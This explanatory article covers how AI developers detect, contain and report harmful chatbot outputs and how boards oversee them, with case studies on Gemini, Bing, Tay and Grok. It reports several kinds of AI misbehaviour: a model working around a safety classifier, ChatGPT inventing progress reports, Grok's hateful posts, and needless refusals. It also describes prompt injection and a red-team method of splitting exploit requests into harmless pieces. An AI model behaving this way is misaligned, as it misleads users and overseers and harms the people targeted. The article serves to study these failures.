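# How AI developers handle harmful chatbot outputs and internal governance crises

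## What is a harmful output, and who in the company is responsible for it?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and xAI makes Grok. These chatbots run on large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots sometimes produce harmful outputs, meaning replies or generated images that are hateful, dangerous, sexually exploitative or damaging to a vulnerable user. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or comes close to it, and its developer has to respond.

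Managers and their staff run the response to a harmful output. A board of directors sits above them, and part of its job is to check the managers' work. The board can check only what it knows about, and it learns most of that from the managers.

### From question to reply

Suppose a user asks Finch, an invented chatbot, why the bakery on her street closed. Finch searches the web, finds a neighbourhood forum, and replies that the owners cheated their customers, as people of their religion tend to do. Finch produced this reply in seconds, using a system that people had begun working on months earlier.

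Developers first train a model on large and varied collections of text so that it learns language, which they call pretraining, and then shape its behaviour in post-training. Anthropic describes the same order for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI does post-training. Staff first show the model good answers written by people or other models. They then have the model answer many prompts, score each answer, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called a reward signal, and OpenAI combines several, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's rules, and whether users like it. The weight staff give each signal affects how the model behaves, and OpenAI admits that choosing the signals well is difficult.

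When the user sends her question, the company puts a system prompt before it, a set of standing instructions that she usually does not see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook for how its models should behave, ranks the instructions that reach a model. Rules that nobody can override come first, then OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from any outside business that has built an app on the model, then the user's requests. Web pages, files and quoted passages have no authority by default, so the model should treat any command in them as information and not obey it.

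Someone may have planted an instruction for chatbots in Finch's forum, an attack that engineers call prompt injection. Models have become much harder to fool in this way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on one of its models, puts resistance to planted instructions at 99.79 per cent in automated tests, up from 96.23. But the forum could also do damage without a planted instruction. If a post just insults the bakers and the model repeats the insult as fact, a defence against prompt injection would not have helped, because the model was not following a hidden command.

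The last layer is classifiers, separate models that label messages as allowed or not. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each for a particular kind of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to write spam, for example, the company's software can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) without using too much computing power or interfering with harmless conversations, which requires compromises. Some checks run only after the user has received an answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists this "offline detection" alongside trained refusals and classifiers.

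The insult could have started at almost any of these points. Engineers can often tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Where the fault lies | What happened | How engineers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model picked up the prejudice from its training text | Ask again with search off and no system prompt, using the model as it was before post-training |
| Post-training | The reward signal favoured replies that users liked, and users liked gossip | Compare the model with the version before the latest update |
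| System prompt | An employee added a line telling Finch not to worry about giving offence | Remove the line and ask again |
| Fetched pages | The forum contained the insult, or a planted instruction | Ask again without those pages |
| The user | She spent ten messages coaxing Finch into it | Ask the question in a fresh conversation |
| Classifier | It missed the reply, or a manager had switched it off to make search faster | Run the stored reply through the classifier |

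When a chatbot produces an insult, the classifier is at fault only for failing to catch it. Several faults can also combine. For example, a careless line in the system prompt can bring out a prejudice that post-training had suppressed. People outside the company can seldom check which faults were involved, because they would need the old system prompt, the earlier model and the logs.

Published safety scores need careful reading because they may cover only the model and not the whole product. OpenAI ran many of the safety tests in the GPT-6 Astra report without the model's outer safeguards, to see how the model itself behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions other parts of the product that people use: memory, users' custom instructions, monitoring and enforcement. The product may be safer than the score suggests if classifiers are running, or less safe if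 the system prompt is bad.

### Kinds of harmful output

Finch's reply is hateful content. OpenAI forbids its models to produce slurs, insults or other language that demeans people for their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. It allows a model to quote a line of extremist propaganda to explain what is wrong with it. The same words can therefore be acceptable in one reply and hateful in another, and a filter that looks only for words will block some acceptable replies and miss some hateful ones.

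How a model should handle requests for dangerous instructions depends largely on the level of detail and the user's purpose. A model may give an overview of an illegal drug and its risks, but not the quantities and temperatures for making it, whatever reason the user offers. In an example from OpenAI, a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre should get the formula, 4/3 πr³, but the model should refuse if the user wants the figure in order to buy enough explosives.

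Sexual content is a harmful output when it involves a child, or a real adult who has not consented. Sexual content involving minors is the only category that OpenAI prohibits in every circumstance, including fiction and user-supplied text. OpenAI is less strict about adult material, and in October 2025 it was exploring ways to allow erotica for adults while still prohibiting sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. An image may not show whether its subject is a real person or consented to it, so a classifier that examines only the image can fail to detect abuse.

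Replies that worsen a user's crisis are probably the hardest harmful outputs to recognise, because each one may look harmless. The Model Spec gives the example of a user who has lost his job, cannot pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. An accurate list of hardware shops could help him kill himself. OpenAI tells its models not to encourage self-harm, delusions or mania, and to point such a user towards people who can help. In some of the tests for GPT-6 Astra, no single message revealed the danger, and the model had to recognise it from the whole conversation.

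OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users expressed suicidal intent and 0.07 per cent showed signs of psychosis or mania, the technology newsletter Platformer reported in October 2025. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures count users in distress and do not show how often ChatGPT answered them badly. They are also rough because, as OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, such rare events are hard to measure.

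What counts as a harmful output also depends on the user's age. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025), and it now applies stricter limits to them on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

These rules all come from one company, OpenAI, and are partly goals. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them, in part because no training process can cover every situation. A harmful output may therefore mean that the model broke a rule. It may also mean that the model followed a bad instruction from the company. More training might correct rule-breaking, but whoever wrote and approved a bad instruction is responsible for it.

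### Detect, contain, explain, repair, report

Computer security has long had a standard sequence for handling incidents. The version from NIST, the US standards agency, consists of preparation, detection, analysis, containment, recovery and review. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same stages for responding to AI systems that escape human control. Handling a harmful chatbot output has five main steps: detecting it, containing it, explaining it, repairing the cause and reporting it.

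A trust and safety team is usually responsible for detecting harmful outputs. Anthropic's team, called Safeguards, includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, engineering and the study of malicious users. The team uses classifiers and human reviewers, and compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. Users and journalists also find problems, as in Finch's case, where the user posts a screenshot.

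Engineers and product managers handle containment, which means stopping the harmful replies even if no one fully understands them yet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists options that include rolling back to an earlier version known to be safe, cutting off access and restricting what an AI agent can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes similar plans from Nvidia, a chip maker that also develops models, to roll back or withdraw a model after serious misuse and to hold regular drills so that staff are prepared. Finch's engineers might turn off forum search for the night. They should keep a copy of everything they change, or they may destroy evidence needed for the next step.

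The people who trained the model and wrote its system prompt have to find the cause of the incident before the company can explain it. If the company publishes a postmortem, which describes what went wrong and what the company will change, legal and communications staff normally influence the wording. The technical teams are responsible for fixing the fault. At Anthropic, Safeguards can work with the training staff to change the models that supply reward signals, or to adjust the system prompt. A careful company also adds a test to detect the same fault before the next release.

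Legal and policy staff report harmful outputs to regulators and, when someone may be in danger, to the police. Executives inform the board. Nvidia says that in severe cases it would also warn other developers through its security bulletin.

No single department is responsible for a harmful output. Senior managers have authority over all the departments, and they also approve releases. Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, has experienced staff try the model by hand, and gives the new version to a small number of users. If the test scores are good but an experienced tester feels that something is off, a manager has to decide whether to go ahead.

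### The board, and what it hears

Many large American companies register in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, directors leave daily decisions to executives. The State of Delaware, in *The Delaware Way*, describes the board's role as overseeing long-term plans and hiring and firing the executives. Courts rarely second-guess directors who act carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest.

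Directors depend on managers for information, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, in the law casebook H2O, explains that directors cannot be expected to verify every detail. The State of Delaware does expect them to read these reports critically, which can help them spot a weak argument but is much less help when managers have left out a fact.

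Delaware's highest court dealt with this problem in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and customers died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no system for learning about food safety, so managers chose what to tell it. The court allowed the suit to proceed, as JD Supra recounts, but did not decide whether the allegations were true. The law firm Jones Day, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), stressed that such claims remain very hard to win. Still, the court's reasoning carries over fairly naturally to AI, since the safety of replies ought to be critical to a company that sells a chatbot, just as food safety is to one that sells ice cream.

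A board safety committee is a group of directors to whom the board delegates work on safety. It has whatever powers the board's resolution or the company's bylaws give it, within legal limits, so one committee may be able to stop a release while another can only ask questions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of a nonprofit parent, which has no owners to collect its profits and controls a for-profit company. A parent can have this kind of control through a special class of shares. Delaware law lets a company give one class the right to elect particular directors, and the holder of that class can generally remove them without giving a reason.

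Some AI developers are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* rules, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. They need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A user harmed by a chatbot therefore can't sue on this ground as a user, but may have other claims against the company.

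A Delaware ruling of July 2026 shows how much discretion PBC directors have. Shareholders of MPower, a student lender, sued over a rescue financing that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25 to 85 per cent. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must try to get the best price reasonably available. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reports that the court did not hold MPower's directors to that standard and dismissed the case. The law protects a PBC director's decision about how to balance shareholders' interests with other interests if the decision is informed, free of conflicts and one that a sensible person could approve. The shareholders had complained only about the search for a better deal, and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other interests. PBC status therefore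 lets directors put safety ahead of price but doesn't require them to, and the protection again depends on their being informed.

Candour means telling a board, a regulator or the public what they need to know to do their job, even when it is unwelcome, as well as not lying to them. Harmful outputs and boardroom disputes belong in the same subject because the managers who decide on a release also largely decide what the board and the public hear about it.

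Suppose that Finch's head of product truthfully tells the directors that a fault in web search led to an offensive reply, and that engineers fixed it within a day. She does not mention that she had switched off a classifier to make search faster, or that a tester had objected before the launch. The directors would probably note the quick repair and move on, though they needed to examine her decision to launch without the classifier. A public postmortem could leave out the same two facts, and its readers, unlike the directors, could not question the tester.

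## Which controls can a company change, and what does each one fix?

A company often responds to harmful outputs with a fast control, then follows it with a slower one. For example, turning off forum search for a night would stop Finch from repeating gossip about the bakers. But it would also stop Finch from finding out when the local library opens, and the gossip would return once search was turned back on. Slower controls get closer to the cause, but the bad replies may continue while engineers work on the fix.

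| Control | What the company changes | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the product offline | Users lose the whole product or one feature | Minutes to hours |
| Rollback | An earlier model or setting replaces the current one | Hours to a day |
| Editing the system prompt | The standing instructions before every conversation | Hours, with some testing |
| Limiting conversation length | Users must start afresh after a set number of messages | Hours to days |
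| Classifiers | Separate models block more messages, or fewer | Minutes to move a threshold, weeks to build a new classifier |
| Routing | A different model answers certain requests | Days to weeks |
| Age limits | Younger users lose access or get stricter rules | Weeks to months, if the company must first build an age check |
| Retraining | What the model has learned | Weeks to months |

Companies seldom publish such times, so these are estimates for a company that has planned for the change.

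### Going offline, and Google's images of people

Taking a product offline stops its harmful outputs whatever the cause, but it also cuts off people who were using the product without trouble, and it does not fix the underlying fault. A developer that has published a model's files for anyone to download cannot switch the model off, because the copies run on other people's computers.

Switching off a single feature does less damage than shutting down the whole chatbot. In February 2024, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from making images of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature, because some pictures of historical scenes showed people whose ethnicity didn't fit the time and place. The rest of the chatbot kept running.

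In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) blamed the feature's errors on two faults. Staff had tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want everyone to have the same ethnicity. But they had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

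Raghavan admitted the mistake plainly, and the two faults he named fit the failures he described. But he did not specify whether "tuning" meant further training or an instruction that Google's software added to each request. An engineer can delete an instruction in an afternoon, while retraining takes much longer, so readers could not judge how hard the repair would be. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back, but he did not describe the tests that Google ran before the launch.

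The repair took about six months. On 28 August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would resume generating images of people with a new model called Imagen 3 (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). Google's *New in Gemini* says paying customers got early access, starting in English. NBC Los Angeles reported that Imagen 3 would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

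### Rollback and the system prompt

Rollback, which restores a model's previous version, works for a fault that began with a recent update. In 2025, OpenAI used it to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Rollback would not fix a prejudice that Finch picked up in pretraining, since the previous version probably has it too. It also removes whatever the update had improved, and apps that businesses built on the newer model may suddenly behave differently.

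Editing the system prompt can be just as fast, because staff only have to change some text. xAI has edited Grok's prompt several times after it gave hateful replies. The effect can be large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September, covers simulated conversations about child safety. The model behaved appropriately throughout in 84 per cent of them without a system prompt, and in 100 per cent with the prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, its chat site.

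That prompt protects only people who use claude.ai. Other businesses can connect their software directly to the model through an API and write their own prompts. Anthropic encourages them to include safety instructions. A system prompt also applies to every conversation, so a line that stops one kind of bad reply can make good replies worse in cases nobody thought to test. The model still has the tendency to give the bad replies, so they may return if someone deletes the line.

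### Bing's five-question limit

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, some of the chatbot's replies were hostile or strange. In a two-hour conversation, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, as Fortune (2023) recounted. It told another user, who had said they were a journalist, that it felt "betrayed and angry", according to an earlier Fortune article.

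Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing, linked the trouble to conversations of 15 or more questions. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. A likely reason for both is that the company's software normally sends the model the conversation so far with each new question, so a dozen angry messages become part of the text that the model continues.

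On 17 February, three days after Roose's conversation, Microsoft limited users to 50 questions per day and five per conversation, after which they had to start a new topic. By Microsoft's figures, the vast majority of users found their answers within five questions, and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But the five-question limit was a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported problems, so it also ended conversations that were unlikely to go wrong.

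Users asked for longer chats. The following week, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that it was raising the limits to six questions per conversation and 60 per day, and would soon test a setting that let users choose the chatbot's tone. Okemwa (2023) reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* that the limits were 30 and 300 by 1 June. In September the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin wrote that "nobody hits 30", according to OnMSFT. He described the limit as mostly a way to slow down automated users and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject.

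The original limit contained the problem by preventing long conversations, but it did not repair the model. The limit of 30 in place by June allowed conversations twice as long as those in which the trouble had begun, so Microsoft was either relying on other improvements or accepting some remaining risk.

Long conversations are still a weakness. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a restriction it had already set, or helped before it had established what the user wanted. A five-question limit would be a poor remedy today because it would rule out much of the work people do with chatbots. It could also cut off a user in crisis while they were asking for help.

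### Classifiers, routing and age limits

A classifier can block a reply without changes to the model. Staff can adjust an existing classifier in minutes, but a new kind of harm may require a new one, and they have to collect examples to train it.

Classifiers struggle when every message looks harmless, because they may not recognise a harmful plan from its parts. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to make it write working attacks on software with known flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. In ten sessions, the testers instead asked for small educational or defensive pieces and never showed the model the target. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, and in all four a weaker model supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1.

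Routing is softer than blocking because the user still gets an answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer questions on some risky topics. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

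When a company routes some requests to a fallback model, answer quality may vary for no reason that users can see. In July many users believed that Fable 5 had become less capable. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) recalls that an outside test found the model unchanged, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had announced the routing a month earlier, but users evidently did not connect it with the poorer answers. Routing also makes the fallback model's safety important. Paddo writes that in Anthropic's own attack tests for Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

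Age limits change who may use a product or which rules apply to each user. Anthropic allows only adults on claude.ai and requires businesses that serve minors with its models to add safeguards. OpenAI accepts teenagers and separately tests how its models reply to users under 18.

A company can write an age rule in a day, but enforcing it takes longer because the company has to find out how old its users are. Children can lie about their age, and adults mistaken for children lose access they are entitled to. Developers have added age checks and parental controls to deal with this, but age limits don't help vulnerable adults.

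### Retraining

Retraining is the only control that changes what a model has learned, so it can weaken a bad tendency at its source. Staff have to work out which examples or reward signals caused the fault, train the model again and repeat the safety tests. Retraining may still fail, since training on one kind of request can change the answers to others.

A new model can also do worse in some areas than the one before it. Fable 5.1 outperformed Fable 5 at most tasks and refused harmless requests slightly less often. But without a system prompt, it replied safely to 94.67 per cent of plainly harmful requests, down from 96.94 per cent for Fable 5. It also scored below another recent model, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to give the dose a user asked for but explained how to inject more safely. Many such replies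 discouraged drug use, and Anthropic deliberately graded strictly, so the lower score may overstate the danger.

### Why tests miss rare failures

After any of these changes, staff should test the product again. Suppose that a fault appears in 1 conversation in 10,000 and that testers run 1,000 independent conversations. Each has a 0.9999 chance of going well, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is:

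1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, testers who run 1,000 conversations have about a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing it. They would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance. If the public has 100 million conversations a day after release, the fault will appear in about 10,000 of them every day.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand versions of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand different conversations, and five-question chats cannot reveal a fault that appears only after fifteen questions, however many chats are run. Microsoft acknowledged that its internal testing would not typically have included such long conversations.

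The Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi told GBH (2023) that a company has to test with customers to find problems like Bing's. He was partly right, but this view also suits a company that wants to release early. Roose ran into the problem in one evening. A few paid testers told to keep talking for two hours could probably have found it too, because deliberately looking for trouble works better than random sampling.

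Companies can also release a new version to a few users first. If 1 per cent of those 100 million conversations used it, about 100 would go wrong each day, but someone would still have to notice them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI has tried. Models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and pick out those where the user's mood worsened. They then look for anything ChatGPT did wrong.

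These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. The method is likely to miss failures that please the user, such as flattery, because they don't worsen the user's mood.

### Blocking too much and too little

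A classifier scores how risky each message looks and blocks those that score above a threshold set by staff. A farmer and a poisoner can ask the same question about rat poison, so a threshold low enough to block the poisoner also blocks the farmer. A better classifier can reduce both wrongful blocks and harmful answers, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. Staff face much the same choice when they train a model to refuse or write its system prompt.

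Anthropic measured both errors for the Fable 5.1 system card, using requests in seven languages and 16 subject areas. The harmful requests were clearly harmful, and the harmless ones touched on sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards in the finished product, such as real-time monitoring.

| Model | Helped with a harmful request: no system prompt | Helped with a harmful request: claude.ai prompt | Refused a harmless request: no system prompt | Refused a harmless request: claude.ai prompt |
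|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The prompt reduced harmful help and increased needless refusals in all four models. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how many people mean harm. If a million people asked Fable 5.1 about sensitive subjects and 1,000 of them had harmful aims, the model without the prompt would help about 53 of the 1,000 and refuse none of the others, at the rates in the table. With the prompt, it would help about 5 and needlessly refuse about 3,400 people.

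There would therefore be about 70 needless refusals for each harmful reply prevented. That is worth accepting if the reply would have helped someone build a bomb, but not if it would only have given a drug user advice that a clinic prints on its leaflets. Real requests are also often less clear than the ones in these tests, so harmful replies and needless refusals may both be more common in practice.

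Anthropic has preferred to block too much on the most dangerous subjects. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, two months after launching Fable 5, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. It kept the restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology. On review, Anthropic was evidently willing to allow most of what the safeguards had blocked.

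Cybersecurity safeguards have a similar drawback. According to paddo's report on Anthropic's published results, the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors, and that this will prevent some harmless work.

A company can ease the trade-off by applying different safeguards to different users. Anthropic offers one model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to vetted organisations. In November, Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had expanded the vetting programmes for biology and cybersecurity. This approach shifts part of the problem to the vetters, who can reject an honest laboratory or admit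 a dishonest one.

### Testing one safeguard at a time

Recent system cards also report attempts at jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards by wording or arranging requests cleverly. Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests and found no jailbreak that worked across all its tasks. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two of them. Anthropic also disclosed that, in rare cases during internal use, the model itself had worked around a safety classifier to finish a user's task.

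In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini had all produced information that could help someone plan an attack (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*).

A weak safeguard can go unnoticed when others run alongside it. SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, tested an early version of an OpenAI model that came out in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the biological classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening.

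SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every such request with the classifiers still off. Versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so a tester who saw only the finished product would have missed the problem. If the early version had been released, the classifiers would have been almost the only protection against those requests.

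## Why did Grok produce hateful and abusive content, and do xAI's explanations hold up?

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter for people aged 18 to 24. Some users tried to make it post vile things, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and it soon posted messages denying the Holocaust. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours. According to the BBC's *Tay*, the company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

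Microsoft's Tay was the first well-known case of a chatbot repeating its users' hate. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's research head Peter Lee apologised for the tweets and wrote that Tay would return only when his team could better anticipate malicious users. He noted that XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot in China, had about 40 million users, but admitted that his team had overlooked this kind of attack.

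Grok has a similar weakness. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and SpaceX now owns, offers Grok as a private chatbot and as an account on Musk's social network, X. Anyone on X can tag the account in a public thread, and the software then sends posts from that thread to the model. A stranger's insult can therefore become part of the text that Grok continues, and everyone can see the reply.

### Two unapproved changes to the prompt

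In February 2025, within a week of Grok 3's release, users who read its system prompt found a new line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and Musk had no part in it. xAI did not say how long the line had been in use.

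Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system working because xAI let users see the prompt, and this openness did help outsiders find the faulty sentence. But he also wrote that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, which means one person could change the instructions for every conversation. The employee's previous job does not explain why that was possible. xAI deleted the sentence but announced no other fix to prevent a similar change.

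Another incident began on 14 May, when Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The term refers to a false claim that there is an organised effort to exterminate the country's white farmers. The replies stopped the same day. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had changed the public bot's prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The company said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process.

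xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to stop employees changing them without review. It also said that it would set up a team to watch Grok's replies day and night.

A prompt change fits Grok's behaviour well. Grok suddenly began raising the same subject under unrelated posts and stopped within hours, which would be hard to achieve by retraining. It is much harder to judge whether the change was unauthorised. Musk grew up in South Africa and had often posted about the killing of white farmers, so critics suspected an order from the top, though they had no direct evidence of one. xAI did not name the employee. It then published only the corrected prompts, so outsiders could not see what had gone wrong on 14 May.

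Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim. That same week it cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust and, when users challenged it, blamed a programming error. Neither explanation is good evidence, because a model can make up an account of its own instructions.

### Sixteen hours in July

According to Maginative, Musk announced on 4 July 2025 that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Two days later, xAI added lines to the published prompt instructing Grok to assume that subjective views in the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them.

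On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In one exchange, it identified a woman by a Jewish-sounding surname and added a remark neo-Nazis make about such names. It also wrote a graphic rape fantasy about a Minnesota lawyer and gave advice on breaking into his home.

xAI stopped the bot's public replies that evening, while private conversations continued, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which left it open to manipulation. The account returned on Saturday 12 July, Dataconomy reported, after xAI had apologised and published a longer explanation.

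Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update restored instructions that xAI had retired. One told Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

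xAI said these lines led Grok to echo the extremism in threads with extremist posts when it should have refused. The company reached this conclusion by removing instructions and testing the results, but it did not publish those tests. It said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. It deleted the old code, "refactored the entire system" and promised to publish the new prompt.

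### Does the July explanation hold up?

xAI's explanation accounts for many of the posts. A model instructed to copy the tone of a thread will tend to write hateful replies in a hateful thread, much as Bing's chatbot had picked up the tone of its users. The timing also fits, since the sixteen hours ran from 11 pm on 7 July to 3 pm on 8 July in California, and the worst posts spread on 8 July.

Other posts are harder to explain this way. On 6 July, more than a day before the update, Grok responded to a user's hints about Hollywood by writing that Jewish executives dominated the major studios and that critics linked this to progressive content. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that Grok introduced the antisemitism itself in one of the most widely shared exchanges. Nobody had posted anything bigoted earlier in that thread for Grok to mirror, and it persisted when several users objected.

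The published prompt also contained a milder version of the instruction that xAI blamed. xAI had deliberately added this line, about politically incorrect claims, on 6 July. It deleted the line from the public file on 8 July, as the scandal broke, which suggests that someone at the company thought it had contributed. Four days later, xAI did not include it among the lines it blamed.

xAI's claim that the model was not at fault is probably the weakest part of its account. None of the restored lines that xAI quoted mentions Jews or Hitler. They covered how Grok should talk, so the content depended on the model and the thread. A better-trained model with the same instructions might have been rude without praising a genocide.

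On the day of its apology, xAI said the model had nothing to do with the posts of 8 July, but Musk came close to contradicting this. According to Maginative, he wrote that day that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was complaining about left-wing replies as well as "mechahitler", so he may not have meant the 8 July posts in particular, but he was saying that a prompt could not fix Grok's politics.

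xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on the night of 9 July, while the public bot was still silent. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The system prompt that Willison obtained contained no instruction to do this.

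On 15 July, xAI confirmed the behaviour. It said that when a user asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions but that it was xAI's product, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. When some users asked for its surname, Grok, which had none, searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's events and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis.

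Grok 4 was not the model behind the posts of 8 July, so this admission doesn't establish what caused them. But it shows that Grok could acquire a political tendency that nobody had written into its instructions. xAI again responded by editing the prompt, which leaves the tendency in the model. The surname replies also show that a harmful output can outlast its cause, because the next model can draw on web pages about it.

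The old instructions probably turned a small problem into a large one. xAI could have shown how much of the problem was in the model by running the same threads with and without the restored lines and publishing both sets of replies.

### Why May's promises did not prevent July

xAI had promised in May that nobody would change the prompt without review. By its own account, the July fault entered through other code, which added retired instructions to what the model received. If the review covered only edits to the prompt itself, it would have missed this. To be reliable, it would have had to cover everything that reaches the model, including text that software adds at the last moment.

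Publishing the prompts did not help, for much the same reason. Users could read the bad line in February, but in July the file on GitHub did not contain the retired instructions, so a careful reader would have thought they were not in use. The monitoring team is harder to assess, because xAI has not said when it first noticed the posts or who decided to stop the bot. Sixteen hours is a long time for a team that is supposed to watch day and night, though much of that time was overnight in America, when fewer people were posting.

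Review also doesn't protect against a bad change that managers want. The line about politically incorrect claims went through the official file two days after Musk had told users to expect a difference. Someone had apparently approved it, so a reviewer checking for approval would have let it through. xAI needed to test the change before release by running it on a few hundred hostile threads and having someone read the replies.

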